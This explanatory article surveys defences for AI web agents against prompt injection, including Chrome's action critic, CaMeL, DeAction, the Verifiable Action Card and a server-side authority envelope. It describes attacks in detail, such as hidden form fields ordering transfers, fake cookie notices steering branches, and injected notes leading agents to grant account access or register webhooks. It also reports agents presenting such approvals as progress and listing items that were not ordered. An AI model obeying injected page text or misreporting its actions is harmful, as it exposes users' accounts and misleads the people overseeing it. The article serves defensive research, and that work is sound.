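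Their own system keeps the review away from the model that chooses the action. At each step, that model receives placeholders in place of strangers' text and writes a small program specifying what to fetch and where to put it. The review can supply the words for the description field but can't change which field is filled. In 6,000 runs without attacks, the system completed 53.6% of tasks, against 55.1% for an ordinary agent, but took about three times as long. Choudhary and colleagues did not measure how often attacks succeeded, because they argue that the design rules out such interference. That argument assumes that every untrusted region is labelled correctly, and they wrote the labelling rules for the tests by hand.

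Nikolić and colleagues also use placeholders. Their agent can ask an isolated second model about the hidden text, and that model normally replies only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. Such an answer cannot carry an injected instruction, but it can be false. In their analysis, an attacker who controlled the answers could make the agent act on the wrong software project. They needed 15 to 30 rules to label a site by hand. A site's owner could supply these fairly easily, but a browser company could not write them for the whole web.

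Planning without seeing the page requires even more preparation. The agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* writes its whole program from the task and a list of the site's operations before it opens the site. That list had to be built by hand for every site. No WASP attack diverted the agent in 84 attempts with each of three models, and it completed 77.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 55.1% for an agent that used only the browser. The paper excludes attacks that change the outcome of a task without adding new actions, such as getting the agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the genuine product.

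## Chrome: a second model that checks each action against the task

In auto browse, the web agent in Google's Chrome browser, a second language model checks each action before the browser carries it out. That model receives the user's task but not the page. Prismata's action gate also withholds most page text from the model that grants permissions, but it evaluates every control on the page beforehand, while Chrome's second model checks only the action the agent has just chosen. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the design in December 2025, and 9to5Google (2026) covered the agent's launch the following month.

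The agent's main model, which Google calls the planner, reads web pages, which exposes it to prompt injection. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that directs the model to prefer user and system instructions over text on the page. A classifier also scans every page while the planner works. The second model checks the planner's actions in case an injection gets past these defenses.

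### From proposal to click

Suppose the user wants the blue kettle in the basket, but a review leads the planner to try to change the account's email address, and it proposes opening the account settings. Before Chrome acts, a separate model built with Gemini, called the User Alignment Critic, receives the user's goal and some metadata about the proposed action. It decides whether the action serves the goal, and can only approve or reject it.

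A new email address doesn't help put a kettle in a basket, so the critic should veto the action. The planner then receives feedback and makes a new plan. If its proposals keep failing, it can return control to the user. As with Prismata's gate, rewording the review can't directly influence the critic.

Google has not published a list of what the metadata contains. If the metadata shows only that the agent is about to click a button on the shop's site, the critic cannot tell "Add to basket" from "Buy now". Including the button's label would let the critic distinguish them, but the label is page text and could carry an injection. Parker rules out "unfiltered untrustworthy web content", which may still allow labels that Chrome has filtered in some way.

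The proposal also comes from a model that has read the page, so an attacker may have influenced the text of a message the planner proposes to type or an address it proposes to open. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly", not that attackers cannot influence it at all. Like Prismata, even a perfect critic would probably not stop fake reviews from steering the planner to a worse kettle.

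### Agent Origin Sets

The critic judges single actions, while Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can act at all. They divide the origins that a task needs into read-only origins, where the agent may read content, and read-writable ones, where it may also click and type. In Parker's example, an agent collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The recipe site could be read-only, but the shop would have to be read-writable.

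A misled planner can carry data only from origins the agent may read to the smaller set of origins on which it may also act. An injection in a recipe comment could still make the agent put the wrong items in the cart, but it could not make the agent open the user's webmail or post the shopping list on a site the attacker runs.

The planner proposes origins, and a gating function decides which are relevant to the task. Like the critic, this function does not receive untrusted web content. A variant of the critic checks any navigation to a new origin, including one that a page starts by itself. Because a web address can carry private data to the server that receives it, ordinary code also allows an address written by the model only if it is known and public. The planner can use pages that the user has explicitly shared in the session.

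In Brave's attack on Comet, the user asked for a summary of a Reddit post, and the agent went to Gmail to get a login code. A gating function given only the task would probably not have approved Gmail. Origin sets don't help against an attack that stays on one site, so in that case the critic has to reject the harmful action.

The first version of the origin sets was also simpler than the full design because, according to Parker, it tracked only the read-writable set. This probably explains why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome's assistant read iframes from other origins. They add that it is unclear how Google decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision resists malicious input. In *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026), Berschadski again described limiting the agent to relevant origins but did not say whether Chrome now tracks both sets.

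Even the full version, which hides frames from unrelated origins, would let through content that a third party's script writes into the main page. As Iqbal points out, the check treats that content as the site's own.

A browser can also ask the user which sites may exchange data. According to *SPIDES* (2026), which presents a different defence for browser agents, SOPGuard requires the user's approval for data flows that would break the same-origin policy. SOPGuard comes from *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), which found that recent agentic browsers allowed fewer such flows than older ones but still allowed some. Google's gating function avoids asking the user but relies on a model to judge relevance.

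### Steps that need the user

Chrome also stops before certain steps so the user can approve them or carry them out. The table combines Parker's list with Google's undated help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

| Step | What Chrome does |
|---|---|
| Starting a task | Shows a plan and waits for the user to start it |
| Opening a banking or medical site | Asks for confirmation, based on a fixed list of sensitive sites |
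| Signing in with a saved password | Asks for permission, and never gives the model the password |
| Sending a message, submitting a form, changing data or scheduling an event | Aims to ask for confirmation |
| Completing a purchase or payment | Tries to pause for permission, or asks the user to finish the step |
| Accepting terms of service or creating an account | May ask the user to take over |

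The list of sensitive sites is the most reliable of these triggers, because ordinary code can compare an address with a list. Recognising a purchase is harder. Chrome triggers confirmations with a mixture of fixed rules and models, and Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. Berschadski makes the stronger claim that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. The help page supports Parker's weaker claim. It lists buying something without the user's permission among the agent's possible mistakes, and describes the user's own monitoring as the most important protection.

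Another version of the help page doesn't mention a plan for the user to review, so Google probably added that step later. Reviewing the plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent does anything. But the plan may already reflect the page the user has open, because Google tells users to check that Gemini understood the "page context". Google doesn't say whether the critic compares actions with the approved plan or only with the original request.

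### Google's missing figures

None of these accounts gives an attack success rate for auto browse or reports how many misaligned actions the critic catches, how often it vetoes a legitimate one, or how much delay it adds. Parker describes automated tests that generate malicious sites and measure the attack success rate after engineering changes, so Google has some of this information. The only security figure in the three accounts is a reward of up to $20,000 for researchers who breach the agent's security boundaries.

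*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) tests the underlying model. According to SecurityWeek, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Gemini 2.0 is an old model and the tests predate the critic, so the best available evidence on Chrome's approach comes from related systems.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

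Google names two inspirations for the critic, the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. *SPIDES* explains that in this pattern a privileged model plans the actions without seeing untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but cannot act. The privileged model uses variables to refer to what the quarantined model has read, without access to their contents.

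CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) turns this into a program. Suppose a user asks an agent to email some meeting notes to the person named in a shared document. The privileged model writes code from the request alone. The code opens the document, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the notes there. An interpreter runs the code. An injection in the document cannot add a step that deletes files, because the program is already complete.

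This property is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines it as confining an agent to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which planned branch the program takes, but cannot add a new one.

The injection could still supply the wrong address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Ordinary code checks these records against a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy could block private notes from being sent to an address taken from an outsider's document.

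Chrome adopts CaMeL's isolation but not its fixed plan. Its planner keeps reading pages and choosing the next action from what it has read, so an injection can still lead it to propose a new action. CaMeL rules out such an action, but in Chrome the critic and, for some actions, the user decide whether it goes ahead.

### Adapting CaMeL to screens

The original CaMeL worked well on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools with clear functions, such as sending an email or reading a calendar. Its plans there were short, averaging 52 lines of code and about five tool calls, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

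This approach doesn't suit ordinary web tasks. A planner without access to the shop's page can't determine where the basket button is, whether a cookie notice covers it, or whether the kettle is in stock. The web entanglement problem also makes CaMeL's policies hard to apply to clicks.

CaMeL-NOVA, a system built by Foerster and colleagues, has its planner predict in advance what might appear. The plan might include a check for a cookie notice and a branch that closes it. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another model call returns yes or no, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. Plans grew to an average of 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of a plan's steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

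The team tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs and Chrome, and reported that it kept up to 57% of a frontier agent's performance. The 57% is 62 of 109 tasks solved with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in at least one of five attempts. The 109 are apparently the tasks the agent had solved without isolation. On a single attempt, the system solved 31, or 28%.

With isolation and one attempt per task, UI-TARS, a small open-weight agent, completed about 22% of all tasks, calculated from the published counts. That is slightly below the 24.4% it completed without the defence. The reported 29.0% with isolation allowed three attempts. Extra attempts are less useful on real websites than on a benchmark, because something has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and a failed attempt may leave an order partly completed.

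CaMeL-NOVA used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A variant that called the planner again at every step, while hiding untrusted output from it, solved a similar share of tasks but used nearly 30 times as many tokens.

Attackers could still influence which branch the program took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice sent the agent to another site, because the plan already included closing cookie notices. Comparing the screenshot with the DOM stopped this for one advertisement format but not for another. Altered images got past the strongest check they tried, which required independent models to agree.

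### DeAction: a guard that looks at the screen

Like Chrome's critic, DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task, but unlike the critic, it also receives the current screenshot and a summary of what the agent has done so far. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) count an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, causes no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and can reasonably be seen as helping to complete the task. An aligned action may still be clumsy or fail, such as opening the wrong menu while looking for the basket.

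DeAction first runs a quick check that approves obvious steps, such as opening an email program when the task is to send an email. For other steps, a model looks for injected instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action means, predicts its result, and compares it with the task. If DeAction rejects the action, it explains why and lets the agent try again, up to a set number of times.

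To measure detection, Ning and colleagues had people label 2,264 steps from 558 runs of computer agents. The labellers marked 1,000 steps as misaligned. Injections caused 562 of these, and the rest were harmful mistakes or irrelevant actions. Because harmful mistakes are rare, the team produced many of them by inserting plausible deviations into ordinary runs. The team used two earlier methods, Task Shield and InferAct, as comparisons. Task Shield breaks the task and the actions into small instructions and compares them. InferAct infers a task from the agent's behaviour and compares it with the real one.

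| Guard and model | Misaligned actions caught | Alarms that were correct | Aligned actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 76.8% | 89.9% | 7% |
| DeAction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 88.2% | 8% |
| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Instant | 86.4% | 73.4% | 25% |
| Task Shield, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 73.6% | 61.3% | 37% |
| InferAct, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 70.1% | 56.0% | 44% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of steps of each kind. Misaligned actions are much rarer in normal use, so most alarms would be false, as with scanners. If one action in 100 were misaligned, about 90% of the alarms from the best version would be false.

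A false alarm does less harm here than in a scanner that blocks the whole page, because the agent can revise its action and continue. In live tests, DeAction used GPT-5.1 Instant, the version with the most false alarms of the three, and success on ordinary OSWorld tasks changed little. It fell from 42.9% to 40.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 26.0% to 30.7% with OpenAI's computer-use agent, and stayed at about 39% with the open-weight OpenCUA-72B. Across these tests and the ones with attacks, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agent corrected 78% of them. DeAction took about 7 of the 28 seconds in an average step.

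On tasks from RedTeamCUA, a security benchmark, the success rate of prompt injections fell from 60% to 6% with Claude, from 42% to 4% with OpenAI's agent, and from 32% to 2% with OpenCUA. The percentages are all even, which suggests about 50 tasks per agent. If so, Claude's 6% would be three successful attacks, and the true rate could be as high as about 16%.

RedTeamCUA is older than DeAction, so its attacks are fixed and not adapted to it. AdaptiveVPI's high success rates against other defences suggest that adaptive attacks would do better. Ning and colleagues also found that well-disguised instructions could get past both DeAction's quick check and its search for injections. In other failures, DeAction misidentified what was at the clicked coordinates or interpreted the task too narrowly.

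### How much of the page a checker should see

An attacker has fewer ways to mislead a checker that receives less of the page, but the checker also has less information about what a click will do. Systems that use the user's task to limit an agent's actions balance these effects differently.

| Checker or planner | What it receives besides the task | What it may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's planner | Descriptions of the tools | Situations it did not foresee |
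| Chrome's critic | Metadata about the action | What an ambiguous control does |
| Prismata's action gate | The control's text and the elements around it in the tree | A control whose effect is explained elsewhere on the page |
| DeAction | The action, the screenshot and a summary of earlier steps | An action that disguised text makes look necessary |

Suppose the kettle's page has a button marked "Continue", with a note beside it saying that clicking will charge the stored card. DeAction can read the note and recognise that the user asked only for a full basket. Chrome's critic doesn't receive the note, so it can't determine that the click will charge the card unless the metadata conveys this. But an attacker could also put a note beside a payment button calling it a necessary step, and that note would reach DeAction but not the critic.

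Earlier steps also matter. On part of their benchmark, Ning and colleagues found that DeAction did worst when its history listed only past actions, better with past screenshots, and best with short written summaries of what had changed. The critic may have the same problem if its metadata covers only the current action, because the purpose of clicking "Continue" often depends on what came before.

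Isolation does not always hurt performance much. Iqbal's INTACT shows its planning model one page element at a time, along with a log of the steps planned so far, and this disrupted only 3.7% of tasks. The log seems to supply much of the context that a single element lacks. INTACT takes its limits on each element from the browser's own rules, not from the surrounding text. A critic could use such metadata to identify that "Continue" submits a form without reading a stranger's words, although it could not use the metadata to establish that the form charges a card.

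A second model can help even when it reads the same page as the agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that models acting as detectors often recognised injections that they followed when acting as agents. It remains unclear whether a critic is safer with or without page content when an attacker keeps adjusting the page. Google could test this by running the critic both ways against the same adaptive attacks and counting its mistaken vetoes as well as the attacks it misses.

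## The Verifiable Action Card: asking the user outside the page

When software can't tell whether an action fits the task, the browser can ask the user, as Chrome does before some purchases and messages. The user judges the action by its description in the dialog. If the model writes that description or copies it from a button, anyone who controls text on the page can influence it, and the user may approve something other than what the browser is about to do.

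*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labeled "Save draft", but it submits a form whose hidden fields order a transfer of 5,000 to an attacker's account. If the approval dialog is based on the label, the user sees a request to save the draft and has no reason to refuse. Security researchers have also forged approval dialogs in released agent products.

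The paper expresses the problem as a formula. Let *a* be the pending action and θ(*a*) its real parameters, such as the recipient and the amount. Ordinary dialogs compute the description σ from the button's label *ℓ* and the model's text *m*:

σ = *f*(*ℓ*, *m*)

An attacker can influence both inputs, so the attack works whenever σ looks harmless and θ(*a*) is not. The Verifiable Action Card, which the team published in September 2026, computes the description from the real parameters and the user's task *I*:

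σ = *g*(θ(*a*), *I*)

An attacker can still choose the account number in the form, but that number then appears on the card.

### From the pending form to the card

The team built the card into a Chromium-based browser with an agent that reads each page as a numbered list of elements. The harness first marks text by its origin. It treats the user's task as trusted and passes everything from the page, including button labels, to the model in a block marked as untrusted data. The design does not depend on the model respecting those marks.

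When the model chooses a click that might have lasting effects, ordinary code examines the element and the form around it in the DOM before the executor acts. It reads the address the form will be sent to, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload, including values in hidden fields, which the model never received. In the "Save draft" example, the code finds the transfer, the attacker's address and the amount of 5,000.

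The code also decides whether the action is a commit, meaning a step the user may be unable to reverse, such as sending, paying or deleting. It ignores the label and looks for structural signs, such as a submit button or a form that uses POST, the request type that sites normally use for changes. It then compares the form with the task and raises the risk level if the task mentions neither the outside recipient nor their address, if it doesn't mention the amount, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to commit. These checks don't require another model.

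The browser shows the result in its own interface, where scripts on the page can't restyle it, add reassuring text or push part of it out of view. The card shows whether the values came from the task or the page, and its most prominent button is the refuse button. If every value matches the task, the user can approve with one tap. A confirmation screen on the website doesn't offer this protection, because Hossen found that the agent may press the approve button without anyone seeing the screen.

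The last step guards against pages that change after the user has approved. A script could display the right payee while the user reads the card, then replace it as the form is sent. The browser records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with those in the outgoing request. If they differ in more than spacing or capitalization, it stops the request and shows the card again.

Other agent software often lacks this safeguard. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill audited ten systems for running agents. They could measure how firmly eight of these systems tied an approval to an action, and four of the eight allowed the action to change after the user approved it.

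### What you see is what you sign

The card applies an older principle from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", which requires signers to see exactly what their signature covers. Hardware wallets for cryptocurrency follow it by showing each payment on their own screen, because malware could alter the payment shown on the computer's display.

European rules for remote payments contain a similar requirement. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code authorising a payment must be tied to the payment's amount and payee, that the payer must see both, and that changing either makes the code invalid. A passkey, a type of login credential stored on a phone, doesn't meet this requirement by itself because it can sign the payment details but doesn't display them. The user still depends on whatever the page or app shows.

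Weng (2026) named the corresponding property for AI agents consent integrity, meaning that an approval reflects the action that will run, whatever the agent wrote about it. Weng's design for coding agents decodes the command about to reach the operating system. According to Irshad and colleagues, it specifies a trustworthy display but does not implement one. Their browser version also has to recover the action from a web page, where a click carries much less information than a command.

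Kodathala and colleagues compared the two sources of description using 15 language models, instead of people, as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent wrote the description and 98% when trusted code produced it from the action. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

Even a truthful description can leave out an action's side effects. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) studied a case where a developer approves an exact command for recording changes in a code repository, and a script that the repository runs automatically then adds another file, which the developer never meant to include. This happened in 9 of 20 runs, with no attacker involved. Wang also built a token that ties each approval to the command's recorded details, but it made no significant difference here because those details never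 changed.

Web forms have the same limitation, since a form determines what the browser sends but not what the site does with it. The "Buy now" button for the kettle might send only a product number, while the price and the stored payment card stay on the shop's server. The Action Card could then show the amount only if the shop supplied it, which is one reason to check the action at the website as well.

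### Rules that can misjudge an action

The card's values come from the real form, but the code uses simple rules to pick out the ones that matter. It recognises a recipient by a field name such as "to", "email", "iban" or "payee", or by a value that looks like an email address. It recognises an amount by a field name such as "price", "total" or "qty". A form in another language may use none of these names.

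The rules can also match too much. The form behind an "Add to basket" button often contains a quantity. Read literally, the published algorithm would treat a quantity of 1 as an amount, fail to find it in the user's request to "put the blue kettle in the basket", and warn the user about an action they had asked for.

Matching names to the task causes similar trouble. One test attack used a stranger's address that began with the name of a person in the user's task, and a rule that compared only names accepted it. The final rule requires the address or its domain to appear in the task. But a user who types "email Sarah" has given neither, so Sarah's real address would also trigger a warning.

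Irshad and colleagues describe two matching errors. The algorithm may miss a recipient the user paraphrased, which they call a false negative that weakens detection, or it may flag a legitimate recipient the user only implied. In the published algorithm, however, a failed match raises the risk level, so both errors would produce needless warnings. A false match, as with the stranger's address, is more dangerous because it lowers the risk level of an attack.

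Recognising a commit is another weak point. Many web applications send data by script, without a conventional form or submit button. The published rules might not treat a click in such an application as a commit, in which case the user would see no card.

The team regards matching errors as a trade-off between security and convenience because the card shows the true values even when the risk level is wrong, though this helps only if the user reads them.

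### The 24-scenario test

The test had 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, each on a page served from the researchers' own computer. The server recorded every submission, so the scores did not depend on the agent's account of its actions. The table combines the results for five models.

| Condition | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed | Confirmations per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
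| No confirmation | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Dialog based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card, without marking page text for the model | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The dialog based on labels was barely better than no dialog. No attack succeeded on any model with the card, while success rates without it ranged from 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for Qwen3.6-27B. The lower figure is 80% in the paper's introduction but 68% in its results table. In a separate run with GPT-4.1, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 0% with the card.

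Little of this protection came from the models' own caution, since agents still tried to carry out the attacker's action in 76% of attack trials with the card in place. Marking page text did not change attack success either, so the protection came from reading the form and applying the rules. That is encouraging for newer models too, although all the tested models are well behind today's best.

The results come from fewer trials than the study design implies. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b ran all 24 scenarios, and Qwen3.6-27B, the model with the 100% result, had only seven trials across all conditions. Three repetitions of 24 scenarios in four conditions would give 288 trials per model, but the paper counts 133 for Gemini and 115 for gpt-oss. It excludes trials in which the agent did nothing or reached no clear outcome, which presumably accounts for the rest.

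If the 293 counted trials were spread evenly, the card faced about 40 attack trials. Zero successes in 40 independent trials would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, but these trials were repetitions of 13 attacks. Two of the 13 were designed to get around the card, one by changing the recipient after approval and the other by pairing the stranger's address with a familiar name. The team leaves a systematic test of changing pages to future work.

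### A program in place of the user

In the test, a short program stood in for the user. It refused every action that the rules had marked as high risk and approved the others. The 0% result therefore shows that the rules and the check at dispatch together caught every attack. A browser that blocked high-risk actions without showing a card would have scored the same.

The comparison with the label-based dialog is also less direct than the paper suggests. The published program gives the simulated human a different rule in each condition, although Irshad and colleagues write that the human was identical in both and only the evidence differed. With the label-based dialog, the simulated human refuses only if the description contains one of five alarming words, such as "delete" or "pay", that is absent from the task. A real user might have been more suspicious of the label, or less attentive to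 the card.

The card also blocked none of the legitimate tasks in the test. However, the researchers had designed those tasks so that a correct gate would allow them, since each either had no outside recipient or specified the recipient and amount. We can therefore infer little from this result about how the card would handle "email Sarah", or "buy the blue kettle" from a user who names no price.

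### How people judge an agent's requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what the program left out. In the study, 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays and saw six harmless and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
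|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The second display is the closest to the Verifiable Action Card, and people who used it still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. Unlike the card, it had no risk warning and did not mark where the values came from, so the card might do better. But two-thirds of the unsafe requests were of a kind that people could not detect from the details of the final action.

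In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the agent to copy the individual entries into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The Verifiable Action Card would truthfully show the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, so the user would have no reason to refuse. The fourth display adds that the file contains the individual entries. Showing this requires a record of how the agent made the file.

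The improvement over the plain log may not be due to that statement of the combined effect. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People using the fourth display also approved 7 of the 40 unsafe requests in which the problem was visible in the action itself, and a lack of information does not explain those errors. Real users might do worse, because half the requests in this study were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert.

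Studies suggest that when people supervise agents, their attention matters as much as the information on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues had 22 people do web tasks containing manipulative designs, half of them alone and half while watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent. Participants could stop the agent when they disagreed with it. They nearly always examined its actions when it asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, but otherwise tended to accept its choices.

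The paper reports that supervision helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows improvement in only ten. Two tasks got worse, and in the other four everyone avoided the manipulation with or without supervision. Supervision helped most with pre-selected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. People often avoided a trap without noticing it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. They also looked less at the rest of the page. One participant accepted a trash bag the agent had chosen, then revisited the site, noticed that it might be a smaller one and said they would not choose it.

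An agent's account of its work can mislead people even without an attack. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its steps and asks for approval before irreversible ones. When one participant ordered a pizza, the agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it although the basket contained only two. The team later designed a clearer display and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

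Interrupting people helps, though less than designers might hope. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic work with agents they had secretly compromised. When a notice at the start warned of possible risks, 8.6% of people noticed something unusual. A permanent reminder raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that stopped the work when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25.0%. Most of these attacks altered the agent's answers, so the figures don't measure how often people would catch a bad payment on a card. Still, three-quarters of people can miss a problem even when an alert interrupts them at the right moment.

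### Approval fatigue

The card's test averaged 0.94 confirmations per legitimate task, so users would see a request in almost every task that changes something. People who see many requests, nearly all harmless, tend to stop reading them, an effect known as approval fatigue. Most of the evidence for it comes from coding agents, which have asked for permission on a large scale for longer than browsers have.

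*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt didn't make clear what would happen. It might show a short command to run a script, but not what the script would do to the user's files. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fails in ordinary use.

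Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a more informative Anthropic test, relayed by the website Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier.

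Users may stop reviewing prompts carefully without noticing. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so a long record of approvals may reflect habit rather than trust. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe lapses in their oversight but might not recognise one as it happened.

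Irshad and colleagues try to limit fatigue by reserving the prominent warning for high-risk actions. This depends on accurate matching rules. If ordinary baskets and familiar contacts often trigger the warning, users will learn to dismiss it, and an attacker's transfer will show the same warning as many harmless actions.

Another option is to ask less often, about larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The gap suggests that people read the plans, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. Zhong and colleagues postpone most of the review until the work is finished. Their file system keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. A browser can seldom do the same, because it can't take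 back a request once a shop or bank has received it.

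## The authority envelope: checking the task at the website

A website's server can refuse a request that the agent and the browser have let through, and it may hold facts that the web form leaves out. Hossen's *The Agent Clicks Approve* (October 2026) therefore puts the check at the website. The service receives an authority envelope, a list of the exact permissions that the user's task authorises, and checks each sensitive request against it.

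The study covers two actions, approving an app's access to an account and registering a webhook. Both stay in effect after the agent finishes, so one mistaken click can expose an account for months.

### Access grants and webhooks

Many apps need data that another service holds. For example, a scheduling app may need to read a user's calendar. Under OAuth, the usual standard for this, the calendar service shows the user a consent screen with the name of the app (the client) and the kind of access it requests (the scope). If the user approves, the service gives the app a token that it can use to access the account later without a password.

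Attackers have long tricked people into pressing that approval button. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* explains that resetting the victim's password or requiring a second login step doesn't end the attacker's access, because the app has its own permission, so someone has to find the grant and revoke it. According to The Hacker News (2026), a phishing service called EvilTokens compromised more than 340 organisations that use Microsoft 365 within five weeks of its launch in February 2026. Its victims entered a code on Microsoft's real site and passed the normal login checks.

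A webhook is an address to which a service sends a message whenever a chosen event occurs. GitHub's *Creating webhooks* describes a typical set-up, in which the owner of a code repository opens its settings, enters the address and selects events such as new code or comments. A team might use a webhook to post updates in its chat. If the address belongs to an attacker, the service sends the attacker the same updates.

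A website can't treat these actions as suspicious by default, because people need them. *WASP*, the benchmark on which Villa and Tan tested Prismata, includes attacks that add an outsider to a software project as an owner. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that a start-up would add a new co-founder in the same way. Whether the action is an attack depends on what the user asked for.

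### A note that leads to an approval

In Hossen's access-grant test, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. An attacker has added two sentences to the page, worded like an ordinary status update. They present an access review as an unfinished step that is holding up the work and link to the consent screen, but they don't tell the agent to abandon its task.

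The agent follows the link to a different origin and presses the approval button, which gives an app called Billing Export Helper access to the user's account, Billing Workspace. The agent reports the approval as progress in its summary.

In the webhook test, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup steps in a guide. The attacker's note lists adding an address as one of those steps, and the agent enters the address in the account's settings as the destination for billing events.

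Hossen ran both tests on a local server with Browser Use 0.13, which gave the model each page as text. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, both well behind the best models of late 2026.

### What the envelope contains

The envelope is the set of permissions that the user's task spells out. For an access grant, each entry combines a client with an account. For a webhook, each entry is a full address. If *E* is the envelope and *q* is the permission in the agent's request, the rule is:

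complete the request only if *q* ∈ *E*

The service receives the envelope before the agent loads any page. Injected text can change the request the agent sends, but it can't add anything to *E*.

| User's task | Envelope |
|---|---|
| Summarise the page about the billing export | Empty |
| Complete the pending setup steps in the guide | Empty |
| Approve Billing Export Helper's access to Billing Workspace | That client with that account |
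| Register a specific address for billing events | That address |

A summary requires no new permissions, so the first envelope is empty and the service rejects every access grant. The second envelope is also empty, because the user delegated the setup without choosing an address. If the envelope allowed any address listed in the guide, whoever wrote that part of the guide would decide where the billing events go.

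Ordinary code does the comparison. For a webhook, the service checks that the submitted address exactly matches the one in the envelope. For an access grant, it looks up the client and account in its own record of the pending request, so misleading text on the consent screen doesn't affect the result.

The service checks the scope less strictly. It confirms that the agent submitted the scope shown on the consent screen, but it doesn't compare that scope with the task. An app chooses the scope it requests, so even an app the user named could ask for more access than the user expected. Hossen acknowledges that a deployed envelope would have to include the scope.

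### Results with and without the gate

Hossen calls the check the authority envelope gate. The table shows the main results, combining both models and both actions.

| Condition | Without the gate: action completed | With the gate: agent sent the request | With the gate: action completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack note on the page | 73 of 73 runs | 70 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| User's task includes the action | 19 of 19 | 73 of 73 | 73 of 73 |
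| Harmless note on the page | 0 of 19 | 0 of 73 | 0 of 73 |

The gate did not make the agents more careful. They obeyed the note in every attack run and often tried again after a rejection. The service rejected all 103 requests they sent in the 70 runs.

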